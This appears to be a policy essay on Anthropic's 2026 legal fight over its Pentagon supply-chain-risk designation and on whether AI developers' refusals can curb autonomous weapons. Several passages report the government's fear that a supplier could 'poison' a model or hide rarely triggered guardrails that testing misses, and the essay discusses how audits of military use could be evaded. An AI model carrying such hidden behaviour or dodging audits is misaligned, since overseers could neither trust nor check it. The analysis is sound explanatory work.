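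Congress passed the 2010 law because it feared that foreign suppliers could plant flaws in military technology. The law defines a supply-chain risk as the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage or otherwise subvert a national security system. To reduce that risk, the secretary can exclude a supplier from such systems, which include those used for intelligence, command and weapons. The law does not let the secretary exclude a supplier from other agencies or forbid contractors to deal with it in their civilian business. The government conceded in court that no statute authorized Hegseth's wider boycott.

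The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 is broader because it covers the risk that "any person" may "manipulate" a product to deny its function. Only the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, can review a designation under the act, so Anthropic had to file two lawsuits on March 9, one there and one in California.

On March 26 the California court suspended the orders challenged there. On April 8 the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the designation under the 2018 law. It weighed the "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against the danger of judges managing military technology during a war, according to Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Since then, a company such as an aircraft maker has been free to use Claude in its commercial business but not to build it into an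 information system for the Pentagon.

### The ruling in California

In the California case, Judge Rita Lin (named in Associated Press, 2026) ruled on August 27 that the government had punished Anthropic for its speech. She relied heavily on the officials' own words. Hegseth had accused the company of "arrogance" and "corporate virtue-signaling", and Michael wrote in his memo that the risk had grown as Anthropic became "increasingly hostile" in the press. The penalties also came one day after Amodei's public statement.

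The government replied that it would have seen the same risk if Anthropic had refused without saying so publicly. Lin was unconvinced, because the limits had been in force for two years and nobody had recorded a supply-chain concern until the dispute became public. Michael's March 4 email also counted against the government, because he had called the company an unacceptable threat two days before telling it that a deal was close.

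The California court found that Anthropic could not disable Claude or change its behavior in the middle of an operation, as Michael had warned it might. Once the Pentagon installs a model, it does not change and Anthropic cannot access it. A new version has to replace the old one entirely, and the Pentagon and its cloud providers test it first. The government offered no evidence to the contrary and made the narrower claim that Anthropic might "poison" a future version. Lin answered that many suppliers of defense software could try to do the same. The only difference was that the Pentagon distrusted Anthropic because of the company's questions and public criticism.

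Lin also held that a company that states its terms openly is not the kind of saboteur the 2010 law describes. The Pentagon had also broken its own procedures. It gave Anthropic no chance to respond in advance and never explained why milder measures would not work. Michael wrote the risk assessment while negotiating with the company, although the rules assign the assessment to the under secretary for intelligence.

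Lin rejected Anthropic's claim that Trump's order violated the separation of powers, and she said repeatedly that the Pentagon could choose whichever AI supplier it liked. Her ruling protects a company from punishment for criticizing the government's terms, but it doesn't give the company a right to sell on its own terms.

### The ruling in Washington

The D.C. Circuit upheld the designation under the 2018 law by two votes to one. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), Judge Katsas, joined by Judge Rao, wrote that a company can "manipulate" its product without any bad intention, and that the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it."

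Anthropic told the court that it could not turn Claude off remotely. The majority replied that the company shapes Claude's behavior whenever it trains a new version, and that the Pentagon could not go on using old versions "trapped in amber". This is the best answer to Lin's point that installed models do not change, because an army that wants current AI must keep accepting new models shaped by its supplier's training choices.

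The majority also accepted the Pentagon's decision to make "a clean break" instead of examining every use of Claude by every contractor. It treated any failure to give advance notice as harmless, because Anthropic later saw and responded to the Pentagon's materials, and Hegseth still refused in June to reconsider. The majority agreed that the Constitution protects Anthropic's advocacy of AI safety, but it found that the Pentagon had excluded the company for rejecting an essential contract term, regardless of what it had said in public.

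Judge Henderson dissented. She thought Congress had deception in mind when it used the verb "manipulate" in the 2018 law, because the word appears alongside "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce unwanted function". In her view, Congress did not write the law to punish a company for openly enforcing limits that the government dislikes.

The majority said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of the 2010 law, so both courts can be right about the statutes. They disagree more directly about why the government acted. Hegseth's January memo supports the majority, because in it he demanded the same contract term from every AI supplier, including those that had said nothing. The memo explains why the Pentagon would stop buying Claude, but not why Hegseth also told aircraft makers to stop buying it. Lin had to judge that boycott, while the majority had to judge only the exclusion of Claude from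 the Pentagon's own supply chain, which is easier to explain without assuming that the government wanted to punish Anthropic.

Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit on October 13 to rehear the case. Anthropic argues that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even without evidence of hostility, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, criticizes the majority for relying on a dictionary at key points when Congress had described the threats that concerned it. The court had not ruled on the request by November 20, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that it would probably agree to rehear the case. Morse cites three major cases since 2018 in which the D.C. Circuit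 reversed rulings favoring the executive branch. Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) reported that the government would probably appeal Judge Lin's decision.

### Who should limit lawful force

Trump and Hegseth both argued that decisions about war belong to the president and the people who elected him. Hegseth accused "unelected tech executives" of trying to "seize veto power" over military operations. The case for this view is that voters can remove a president who misuses force, and Congress can change the law, but neither can replace the head of a software company. If each supplier set its own rules, a commander might also have to work under several sets at once.

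The government gave two examples of how a supplier could interfere. Michael said that at a meeting on December 4, 2025, Anthropic's leaders proposed that the Pentagon call them in real time if it needed an exception to one of the limits. After American forces captured Nicolás Maduro in January, an Anthropic executive questioned a contractor about Claude's part in the operation. Michael wrote that this left him unsure whether the company might disable its software.

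Anthropic suggested that the second episode was a misunderstanding, and Amodei told the Pentagon before the designation that the company had no objection to that use. The proposed phone call is harder to dismiss because, although Anthropic presumably offered it as a concession, it would have involved a company employee in an urgent military decision. A flat prohibition would intrude less, because a commander could plan around it.

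Anthropic's lawyer, Dunbar, answered the argument about authority by saying that the government can decline to buy a model that does not meet its needs, according to Bloomberg Law's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026). An elected government's right to decide what its forces do does not give it a right to every supplier's help. Congress provided the Defense Production Act for cases where the government needs a product that a company will not sell. Hegseth threatened to use that law but instead used one written for untrustworthy suppliers.

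The strength of this reply depends on whether the Pentagon can buy from other companies. If only one company made an adequate model, its terms would constrain the armed forces much as a law does, even though nobody had voted for them. By Hegseth's own account, the Pentagon had many other vendors. The government's argument will get stronger if the market narrows to one or two suppliers, or if switching models becomes much slower.

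Amodei also argued that "lawful" was an inadequate limit on surveillance, because lawmakers had not anticipated what AI makes possible. If he is right, that is mainly a reason for Congress to write new laws, because a company's refusal protects people only from its own product, and only until the company changes its policy.

The government's other argument was about trust. Its lawyer, Sharon Swingle, told the D.C. Circuit in May that there was a "very real prospect of new red lines", according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026). Katsas pointed out that Claude would be unpredictable even if Anthropic could not switch it off. Lawfare describes a related worry, that Anthropic might build undisclosed guardrails into its products to act on its private moral views. Testing might miss a guardrail that takes effect only in rare circumstances.

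A supplier with strong moral views might be more tempted to tamper with its product than an indifferent one, but a company that planned to do so would have every reason to sign the contract and keep quiet. Anthropic instead announced its limits and offered to help with its own replacement. A signature would not have removed the danger either. The government told Lin that Anthropic could secretly alter a model whatever the contract said, yet Hegseth had been willing to drop the threatened designation if the company signed.

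The government's later conduct also suggests that its alarm was limited. In April, White House officials discussed working with Anthropic on Mythos, a newer model. Lin cited news reports that the National Security Agency, part of the Defense Department, had begun deploying it. An agency might reasonably use a risky product for defensive work under close supervision, but the government gave Lin no evidence to explain its choice.

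The majority's reading of "manipulate" could apply to other suppliers too. Suppose a company trains its next model to refuse to identify people from photographs, announces this in advance, and applies it to all customers. That change would deny the Pentagon a function it may want, as would most safety features, including the filters OpenAI runs on its Pentagon work. The secretary would still have to find a risk to national security and rule out milder measures, but the majority did not closely examine how Hegseth had done either.

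### Who took over the work

OpenAI announced its agreement with the Pentagon within hours of the break with Anthropic. Amodei called the safeguards in that agreement "safety theater" in an internal memo that the press later published. Google, xAI and other suppliers also accepted the Pentagon's terms.

Replacing Claude was evidently a large but manageable job for the Pentagon. It had moved most of its classified work off Claude by about the start of September, when the 180-day removal period ended. Vincent (2026) reports in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* that officials had fast-tracked the migration and were already deploying advanced models tuned for military use.

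Anthropic's refusal itself had little visible effect on the military's supply of AI. The company was willing to keep supplying Claude for all but two uses, and the Pentagon chose to give up the permitted uses as well. The California court's account of the negotiations mentions no autonomous weapon that was held up for lack of Claude. If the move away from Claude delayed any military work, the blacklisting caused most of that delay.

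### What the refusal cost Anthropic

Anthropic's Pentagon contract was worth at most $100 million a year on average. The company told Lin that the full set of penalties could cut its 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars", at least twenty times the contract's average annual value. It also expected to lose between half and all of its revenue from defense contractors and related clients. Anthropic made these estimates while asking a court for help, but the difference in scale makes sense because many firms that sell to the military also have large civilian businesses, and Hegseth had told them in his post to stop dealing with Anthropic altogether.

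More than a hundred business customers soon contacted Anthropic with doubts about dealing with it, and investors raised similar concerns. One partner with a contract worth millions of dollars a year switched to a competing model for Food and Drug Administration work unrelated to weapons. Several law firms suggested that clients with Pentagon contracts reconsider their relationship with Anthropic.

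The government argued that Anthropic had not really suffered, citing a rise in its valuation and news reports from April and June that its revenue was growing. Lin gave this little weight because her order had suspended most of the penalties by then. The D.C. Circuit was more doubtful, saying in April that the extent of the financial harm was "not fully clear", according to PBS.

None of these figures isolates the commercial effect of the refusal. Revenue might have grown faster without the dispute, or the publicity might have attracted customers. Some people boycotted ChatGPT over OpenAI's agreement, and a few may have moved to Claude. Despite its refusal, Anthropic still grew in the months after Lin's injunction. Another company could not count on the same court protection, especially if defense made up a larger share of its sales or it had less money for lawyers.

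### Whether others adopted the limits

Anthropic attracted many supporters in court. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's copy of the docket lists briefs from retired military officers, 149 former judges, Catholic theologians, and employees of OpenAI and Google writing in their personal capacities. A group of investors also filed one, and the Interfaith Center on Corporate Responsibility later joined them. But filing a brief for Anthropic does not commit the filers to adopt the company's limits. Trade associations, which also supported the company, complained mainly about terminated contracts and the lack of clear rules for their members.

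The employees' briefs are better evidence that Anthropic's refusal affected industry norms, because the employees build competing models and had no obvious reason to help a rival. Their employers still accepted the language that Anthropic had rejected. OpenAI's public red lines include a ban on directing autonomous weapons, so Anthropic may have made it harder for a competitor to stay silent on the subject. But OpenAI's contract is weaker than its public statement, so any influence is clearer in what the company said than in what it agreed to.

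The 2010 law gave Congress a chance to question the designation by requiring Hegseth to tell the relevant committees which milder measures he had considered and why they would not work. He sent six identical letters that left this out, and the California court's order indicates that Congress did not ask for more. The executive branch moved further from Anthropic's position, and in November American diplomats in Geneva opposed binding rules on autonomous weapons.

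The clearest effect on other companies may be caution. Lin concluded that officials had meant to make a public example of Anthropic, with other AI companies and defense contractors as the likely audience. Henderson warned that whoever replaced Anthropic would have to agree to the Secretary's demands "or risk being designated a national security threat". The Computer & Communications Industry Association's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) similarly says that the ruling leaves contractors more uncertain.

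Under the D.C. Circuit's ruling, a supplier gains little by refusing quietly, because the majority treated the rejected contract term, rather than the publicity, as the reason for the exclusion. A company can avoid this risk by never becoming a supplier or by withdrawing before it signs, as Google did in the drone swarm contest, because the Pentagon then has no product to remove.

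## Whether AI refusals can do what landmine and cluster munition refusals did

The Pentagon had an agreement with OpenAI within hours of breaking with Anthropic. Anthropic's refusal did about as little to limit supply as the landmine renunciations of 1997. Yet mines and cluster munitions did become disreputable in much of the world. Whether AI companies can help make autonomous weapons disreputable too depends on whether outsiders can recognize the weapon and its victims, how much armies want it, what companies lose by refusing, how many other suppliers exist, and whether governments are writing rules that a refusal could influence.

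### What outsiders can see

Anyone who digs up an antipersonnel mine can tell what it is. *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* (Scharre and Lamberth, 2022) reviews attempts to restrain weapons, from ancient bans on poisoned arrows to the cluster munitions treaty. It finds that when each side's restraint depends on the other's, both need a way to see what the other is doing. Official inspectors aren't always necessary. In the First World War, for example, Germany withdrew a serrated bayonet after reports that British and French troops were torturing and killing soldiers they found with one.

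Captors can't find a targeting algorithm by searching a prisoner, and even if inspectors could read a drone's software, its owner could replace it after they left. Lena Trabucco, a legal scholar writing for the Hoover Institution, contrasts autonomous weapons with chemical weapons, whose stockpiles inspectors could count and destroy.

AI developers' refusals are clearly harder to verify than those of landmine and cluster munition makers, but developers could reduce the difference by refusing work that outsiders can observe more easily. Scharre and Lamberth suggest that governments worried about swarms of small autonomous drones could ban all small armed drones, however simple their software. Some Cold War treaties similarly limited whole classes of missiles because it was hard to check which ones carried nuclear warheads. In 2022, six robot makers promised not to arm their general-purpose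 robots, which is also easier to check because a gun on a robot is visible in a photograph. An AI company that refused to work on any armed drone would lose more business than Anthropic risked with its limit, but outsiders could more easily detect a breach.

Victims of autonomous weapons are also harder to identify than victims of landmines. *Prospects for the Global Governance of Autonomous Weapons* (Bode, Huelss and colleagues, 2023) describes the most famous case. In 2021 a UN panel suggested that Turkish-made Kargu-2 drones had hunted down retreating fighters in Libya without direct human control. The manufacturer's chief executive replied that the drone can't select a target and attack unless an operator pushes a button. The wreckage and the wounds could fit either account. An army can deny that a mine was its own, but it can't claim that a soldier was watching and chose to set it off.

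Opinion could change quickly after an atrocity. Scharre and Lamberth note that people did not fully grasp the horror of poison gas or nuclear weapons until armies used them. They add that taboos do not follow strict logic, since it isn't obvious why poison is worse than a bullet or why being blinded by a laser is worse than being killed. Autonomous weapons might therefore attract a strong taboo even if they kill no more people than other weapons do. Campaigners would need a case with much better evidence than there was in Libya that a machine chose the target.

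### How much armies want the weapon

Scharre and Lamberth consider a weapon's military value the most important influence on whether states want to restrain it. Popes banned the use of crossbows against Christians in 1097 and 1139, but crossbows were in widespread use by the end of the century. Armies expect far more from autonomy than they did from mines, so a company that refuses to supply it is asking its customer to give up more military value.

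Chemical weapons are the most encouraging exception. Gas is useful even when it kills nobody, because it forces the enemy to fight in masks, yet most armies have not used it. Scharre and Lamberth attribute much of this restraint to fear of retaliation. They write that Germany used gas extensively in the Second World War, but never against a power that could retaliate in kind.

A company cannot create that fear. When an American developer refuses, it can at most restrain American forces, and China's army gains no new reason to hold back. This serious weakness explains why OpenAI's argument about adversaries persuades people who dislike autonomous weapons. A refusal could contribute to mutual restraint only if governments on both sides adopted the same limit.

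Developers do have one advantage over the mine companies, which renounced a weapon that armies had stockpiled by the million. A ban on a new weapon does not require armies to give up weapons they already depend on. But this advantage is shrinking. Bode and colleagues point out that air defenses, guided missiles and other systems have used autonomy in targeting for decades, and armies are buying more of them.

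### What refusing costs

The mine suppliers gave up very little and faced no serious punishment. A large AI company can also afford to lose a single military contract, since most of its customers are civilian. The danger comes from the government's other powers, as the Pentagon showed when it labeled Anthropic a supply-chain risk. Anthropic told prospective shareholders in October 2026 that the dispute could cause "significant reputational harm" however the litigation ends. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction, the Pentagon* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company also warned that customers might delay or cancel purchases or demand extra protection in their contracts.

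A government can hurt a developer in ways that have no official connection to weapons. In June 2026 the Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from using Anthropic's two newest models, and the company took them offline. Roytburg (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO pitch has a new problem*, reports that a security weakness found by Amazon's researchers prompted the ban, so it was not clearly retaliation. But Hegseth used it to boast that the Pentagon had thrown Anthropic out "forever". If another company's board were deciding whether to copy Anthropic, it would have to consider every license and approval the company might need from an administration it had offended.

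Refusing costs AI developers more than it cost the mine suppliers, so fewer of them will refuse. Those that do will be more believable. Skeptics could say that many mine companies were giving up business they had already lost, but they can't say that of Anthropic.

### How many suppliers must refuse

A buyer needs only one willing supplier. If *n* companies can do the work and each independently refuses with probability *p*, the chance that all refuse is *pⁿ*.

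| Chance that each company refuses | All of 3 refuse | All of 5 refuse | All of 10 refuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.13 | 0.03 | 0.001 |
| 0.8 | 0.51 | 0.33 | 0.11 |
| 0.95 | 0.86 | 0.77 | 0.60 |

If five capable suppliers each refuse independently at a rate of 0.8, all five refuse about a third of the time. With ten suppliers, all refuse about one time in nine. A rate of 0.8 is also generous. By April 1997, only 17 of the 47 companies that Human Rights Watch approached, or 36 percent, had renounced landmines. At that rate, five suppliers would all refuse about six times in a thousand. Of the seven AI companies whose responses to the Pentagon's "lawful use" terms are public, only Anthropic refused.

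However, companies do not decide independently. Suppose the political climate favors refusal half the time, and each company then refuses with probability 0.98. The other half of the time the climate is hostile, and the probability is 0.62. The average is still 0.8, but the chance that all ten refuse rises from 0.11 to 0.41, almost entirely because of the favorable periods. If companies decided independently, campaigners would have to raise each one's probability above 0.91 to get the same result. Campaigners therefore have more to gain from getting companies to act together, for instance through a shared pledge, than from making each one slightly more willing to refuse.

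Retaliation against one company also affects all the others at once, making them less likely to refuse. If the treatment of Anthropic lowered the probability of refusing from 0.8 to 0.5 for each of ten other companies, the chance that all ten would refuse would fall from about one in nine to about one in a thousand. Each refusal also leaves more business for the companies that accept, as Hughes's departure from the mine business may have done for Alliant.

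The most complete restriction of supply in Scharre and Lamberth's history nearly eliminated guns from Japan. In 1607 the Tokugawa government ordered all gunsmiths to move to one city, and two years later it began paying them salaries whether or not they made guns. It bought a few dozen large guns one year and 250 to 300 small ones the next, at very high prices, and some gunsmiths switched to making swords. The restriction lasted about 250 years, until an American fleet arrived with far better cannons. It worked because the government controlled all the suppliers, was the main customer and faced no threatening rival, and AI companies that refuse have none of these advantages.

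### Delay and worse weapons

A refusal might do some good by delaying a weapon, even if it falls short of total denial. Anthropic's case suggests the delay would be short. By mid-June 2026, less than four months after the break, the Pentagon said it had moved at least two-thirds of its AI work to other models, according to Roytburg. It also announced that it would stop depending on a single AI provider. The next company to refuse will probably cause even less disruption, because the Pentagon has learned to keep alternatives ready.

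A refusal might also leave the army with a less reliable weapon. Suppose the most careful developer's system would wrongly attack a civilian vehicle once in 1,000 engagements, and its nearest rival's would do so three times in 1,000. If the careful company refuses and the army uses the rival's system in 10,000 engagements, there will be about 30 wrongful attacks instead of 10. The refusal protects civilians only if the army waits, uses the weapon much less or keeps a competent person in charge. This is a problem for refusals based on concerns about reliability, because the companies that worry most about errors are probably the ones whose systems would make the fewest.

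The calculation changes for people who object to machines choosing human targets at all, since they would find the careful company's weapon unacceptable too. It also changes if a refusal affects what other companies and governments do later. That effect is hard to estimate, but it is the main reason to refuse, and counting the errors from a single purchase leaves it out.

### Open models and work done in-house

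The calculation so far counts only companies that an army could hire. But some developers publish their models' weights, the numbers that determine how a model behaves, and anyone who has them can run the model without asking permission. Grogan (2026) argues in *The End of the Foundation Model Era* that a government holding the weights no longer depends on the seller's policies, because the seller cannot take the model away. The government can also retrain the model on secret data, and Grogan expects a separate, classified branch of AI to develop that outsiders cannot see or measure.

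Open models have caught up with commercial ones for most tasks, according to Grogan, but the best closed models still lead on the hardest work. An army can often use a model that is some months behind, so a developer's refusal denies it at most the lead that the developer's model has over open ones. A company that publishes its model's weights can no longer withhold the model. It can forbid weapons work in the license, but a foreign army is unlikely to fear a lawsuit.

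Governments can also build their own systems. Grogan cites a reported training cost of less than $6 million for DeepSeek's R1, a Chinese reasoning model released in January 2025. That figure excludes earlier research and the price of the hardware, but even ten times as much would be far less than the $829 million that the US Army may spend on Israeli cluster shells. Hiring people who can do the work is harder than finding the money, so refusals by individual engineers might slow an army more than refusals by their employers.

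Large language models may not be the technology that matters most for autonomous drones. A drone that must recognize a truck while an enemy jams its radio needs a small program that runs on board, and many firms and universities can train one. The Harpy searched for targets long before anyone offered Claude to the Pentagon. If every leading AI company refused, armies would lose help with planning attacks and writing software, but they could still make drones that attack on their own.

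Computer chips offer a narrower point of control. Scharre and Lamberth recall that in 2020 the United States cut the Chinese company Huawei off from advanced chips by restricting the use of American manufacturing equipment, even though the chips came from Taiwan. A government could similarly restrict the chips that train large models. But chips that run a small model on a drone are more like Vishay's resistors, ordinary parts whose makers often don't know who ends up with them.

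### A treaty for refusals to feed

The timing is better for AI developers than it was for the mine companies. The governments in the Ottawa process had already decided on a ban, whereas those in the CCW have until 2028 to produce an instrument and still disagree about almost everything it should contain. Bode and colleagues argue that a treaty negotiated elsewhere would be worth having even without China, Russia and the United States. In either forum, diplomats need definitions and evidence that developers could supply.

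The delay is a problem because norms can form without a diplomatic agreement. Bode and colleagues argue that armies create norms through what they repeatedly do, often without saying so. Their example is air defense, where the operator may have only a few seconds to veto an attack the machine proposes. Nobody publicly decided that this was enough human control, but it became normal. Contracts may create norms the same way. Six large companies have accepted "lawful use" language since February 2026, and if more follow, that phrase could become the accepted standard before the diplomats agree on another.

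### Refusal as testimony

Refusals could still influence governments because AI developers understand their products better than their customers do, and a developer that calls its own product unfit to choose targets is speaking against its commercial interest. The mine suppliers had no comparable authority, because Vishay's engineers were experts on resistors, while the people who knew about the amputations mines caused were surgeons. If Anthropic or Google published how often their models misidentify vehicles, or how easily a smudged camera or a deliberate trick can cause errors, officials would find it harder to argue that the subject is too vague to regulate.

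Other companies can also adopt the limits set by a refusal. Scharre and Lamberth find that simple prohibitions, such as "no gas", hold up better than rules that allow a weapon only in some circumstances. "No fully autonomous weapons" is almost as simple. Anthropic has said that its limits concern broad areas of use and that decisions about particular operations belong to the military. The limits are easier to defend because a company that copied them would not have to judge individual battles.

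Finally, a company that crosses a well-known line can face a backlash. Some of OpenAI's customers and staff rebelled over its Pentagon agreement, and the company felt it had to publish red lines of its own. Scharre and Lamberth write that an agreement's legal status seems to make little difference to whether states keep it. The United States and the Soviet Union, for example, held back from neutron bombs without any formal agreement. A line that begins in a company's policy can therefore have some effect without becoming a treaty.

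Anthropic's wording limits how much its refusal can do. The company says in its *Statement on the comments from Secretary of War Pete Hegseth* that it supports all lawful national security uses apart from "two narrow exceptions". Campaigners who cite Anthropic must also accept that it endorses nearly every other use, including help with choosing targets. Its argument about reliability will also no longer apply if error rates fall far enough, because the same experts will then have to say that the weapons are acceptable.

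A conditional refusal might contribute more to regulation than to a ban. The cluster munitions treaty sets similar conditions by listing the features that exempt a munition. A developer could propose equivalents for autonomous weapons, such as a maximum error rate measured by an independent laboratory under jamming and bad weather, and promise to refuse any customer that would not meet them. Other companies could adopt these standards, and diplomats could debate them. Amodei's condition, that the systems become reliable enough, is too vague for them to adopt or debate.

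Reversals damage a norm more than cautious wording does. In 2018, Google showed that a very large company could withdraw from military work. In 2025, it explained that AI had become too common and international competition too intense for its old pledge, and any other company can give the same explanation. OpenAI made a similar change more quietly. A company considering a refusal can now see that two leaders in its industry tried one and gave it up. Anthropic's refusal has survived a threat and the punishment that followed, which makes it better evidence of conviction than Google's was, though it has been public for less than a year.

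### The legal risk of refusing together

The arithmetic favors joint refusals, but American antitrust law makes them risky. Section 1 of the Sherman Act prohibits agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade, which can include agreements not to deal with a customer. In 1990 the Supreme Court ruled against a group whose customer, like that of the AI companies, was a government. About a hundred lawyers in Washington, D.C., had jointly stopped taking new cases for poor defendants until the city raised their fees. They argued that they were making a political point and that better pay would mean better representation, but the Court treated the boycott as plainly illegal.

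The comparison is imperfect because the lawyers wanted more money, whereas AI companies that refused to power autonomous weapons would be giving some up. In 1982 the Supreme Court protected a boycott of white merchants in Mississippi by Black customers seeking civil rights, but those boycotters did not compete in the trade they were restricting. The Court has been unsympathetic to competitors who say their restrictions serve the public good. In 1978 it rejected engineers' argument that their ban on competitive bidding kept buildings safe. AI companies could argue that a narrow agreement on autonomous weapons would leave them competing on everything else. They might win, but few legal departments would want to risk a case, especially when the customer's own government enforces antitrust law.

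Companies can lawfully reach the same position separately. Motorola published its policy and others adopted the wording, apparently because Human Rights Watch urged them to and not because they had agreed among themselves. A pledge organized by a nonprofit and open to everyone, like the Future of Life Institute's, is probably safer than a private deal between the five companies that could fill an order, though it still carries some legal risk. The closer a pledge comes to an agreement among all the capable suppliers, the more it could affect supply and the greater the legal risk.

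Governments can coordinate suppliers without this problem. Scharre and Lamberth cite the Australia Group, an informal arrangement among states, formed in 1985, that restricts exports of technologies for making chemical and biological weapons. Many of those technologies have peaceful uses, as AI does. Countries that want a treaty on autonomous weapons could similarly agree to require licenses to export targeting software. Their companies would then be following the law when they turned a customer down, and a rival in the same country could not take the order.

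### Checking whether a refusal holds

A company that supplies an army with an AI model may not know whether the army is respecting the company's limits on its use. How much the company can see depends on where the model runs. If the army uses the model through the company's cloud, the company can keep records and block some requests, as OpenAI says it does. If the model runs on a classified network cut off from the internet, the company sees nothing unless the army gives the company's staff access. If the model runs on a weapon such as an exploding drone, even the army may have only partial records after the drone explodes.

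The simplest technical limit is for AI companies never to hand over the model's weights, so that a drone that loses its connection also loses the model. This works best against weapons that must keep operating when an enemy jams the signal, which are the weapons armies most want autonomy for.

A drone that stays connected could still get targets from the model, but a contract could address that by defining human control. Bode and colleagues draw on research into human operators to list three requirements: the operator should understand how the system reaches its decisions, know enough about the situation, and be able to question the system's proposals. A contract could turn these into terms that leave a record, such as requiring training, showing the operator the evidence for each target, and setting a minimum time before approval. The software could then withhold each target until a named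 officer had signed for it electronically, and the signatures would make it easy to spot an operator who approved 600 targets in a shift.

The developer's own staff may not be allowed to read those records, but an auditor with a security clearance could examine a random sample and publish only whether the limits had held. If one session in 1,000 involves a forbidden use, an auditor who reads 1,000 sessions has a 63 percent chance of finding at least one, and an auditor who reads 3,000 has a 95 percent chance. These odds assume that the army records everything. An army that wanted to cheat would move the forbidden work to another supplier's model or an open one, which the auditor has no right to inspect. The company promised only that its own product would not be involved, and the audit could still establish that.

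Scharre and Lamberth mention better tools that may become available, such as methods that would verify what software does without revealing its secrets, continuous monitoring that detects changes, and limits built into the hardware. They consider inspections a weak solution until such methods can handle quick updates. U.S. law is also an obstacle, because the D.C. Circuit's reading of the 2018 supply-chain law may let the Pentagon treat a limit built into a model as a risk, even when the developer has disclosed it.

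Outsiders know even less than the developers do. Campaigners identified the mine suppliers through court files and procurement records, and much of what the public knows about AI contracts has come from a lawsuit and from leaks. Such documents can show who sold what to whom but rarely how the army used it, so a company's refusal will be hard to believe unless the company publishes the clause containing it and lets someone independent check.

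### What shareholders can do

Anthropic went public in November 2026, but investors who buy its shares can't outvote its founders. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, explains that all the ordinary shares together carry at most 49.9 percent of the votes. A single special share, held by a company that the seven co-founders own, carries the other 50.1 percent. Another special share lets the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of up to five trustees, elect a majority of the board. According to the prospectus, buyers of ordinary shares generally "will not be able to affect the outcome" of a vote.

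A shareholder resolution on mines and cluster bombs at General Electric won 3.3 percent of the vote. At Anthropic, a resolution could win every vote cast by the public and still fail. The public decides the result only if a majority of the founders cannot agree on how to vote their special share, because its votes then divide in the same proportions as the public's.

The founders' supervoting power prevents investors from forcing Anthropic to adopt stricter limits, but it also protects the existing limits from any fund that wants the company to make peace with the Pentagon. According to The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO*, insulating the founders from outside shareholders was part of the purpose. Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, which must weigh its mission against its shareholders' interests. Axios' *Anthropic IPO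 storylines to watch* (2026) suggests that some investors may pay less for the stock as a result.

The limits therefore depend heavily on a few people. The founders' special share lapses if, for 90 days, fewer than three of the seven remain in the company that holds it. The trust's share has no expiry date, but the trustees can change. One of them, Richard Fontaine, runs the Center for a New American Security, the think tank where Scharre works. Neither the founders nor the trustees have bound their successors to refuse autonomous weapons.

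Amazon and Google have more power to change Anthropic's limits than any pension fund does. Their Anthropic stock carries no votes, but they provide much of the computing that Anthropic runs on, and Grogan describes AI developers' dependence on such partners as existential. Both companies have accepted the Pentagon terms that Anthropic rejected, but there is no sign that either has used this power.

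Investors could instead refuse to hold companies that supply autonomous weapons. Evidence from other industries suggests this would barely raise the companies' cost of capital, and it would be expensive for the investors. The handful of cluster munition makers were easy to leave out of a portfolio, but Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Nvidia are among the largest companies in the world, and a fund that sold them would no longer track the market as its clients expect.

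It isn't clear that any large fund excludes companies specifically for making autonomous weapons. Norway's fund came closest in 2020. It cannot currently exclude any company on ethical grounds, according to *Hva skjer med Oljefondets investeringer?* by ICAN Norge, the Norwegian branch of the campaign against nuclear weapons. Tveitdal (2026) reports in *Vil ikke skjerpe oljefondets klimakrav* that the committee that reviewed the fund's rules would allow economic considerations to outweigh ethical ones. Under such a rule, the largest technology companies would be among the hardest to exclude, because the fund would have the most to lose by selling them.

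An exclusion list would also need a way to identify who makes the weapon. For cluster munitions, PAX could look for a brochure or test video that showed submunitions. An investor might similarly start with companies that advertise weapons able to find and attack targets on their own. That would catch some drone and missile makers but miss a company that sells an army a general-purpose model under a contract allowing any lawful use, because that company would not advertise a weapon.
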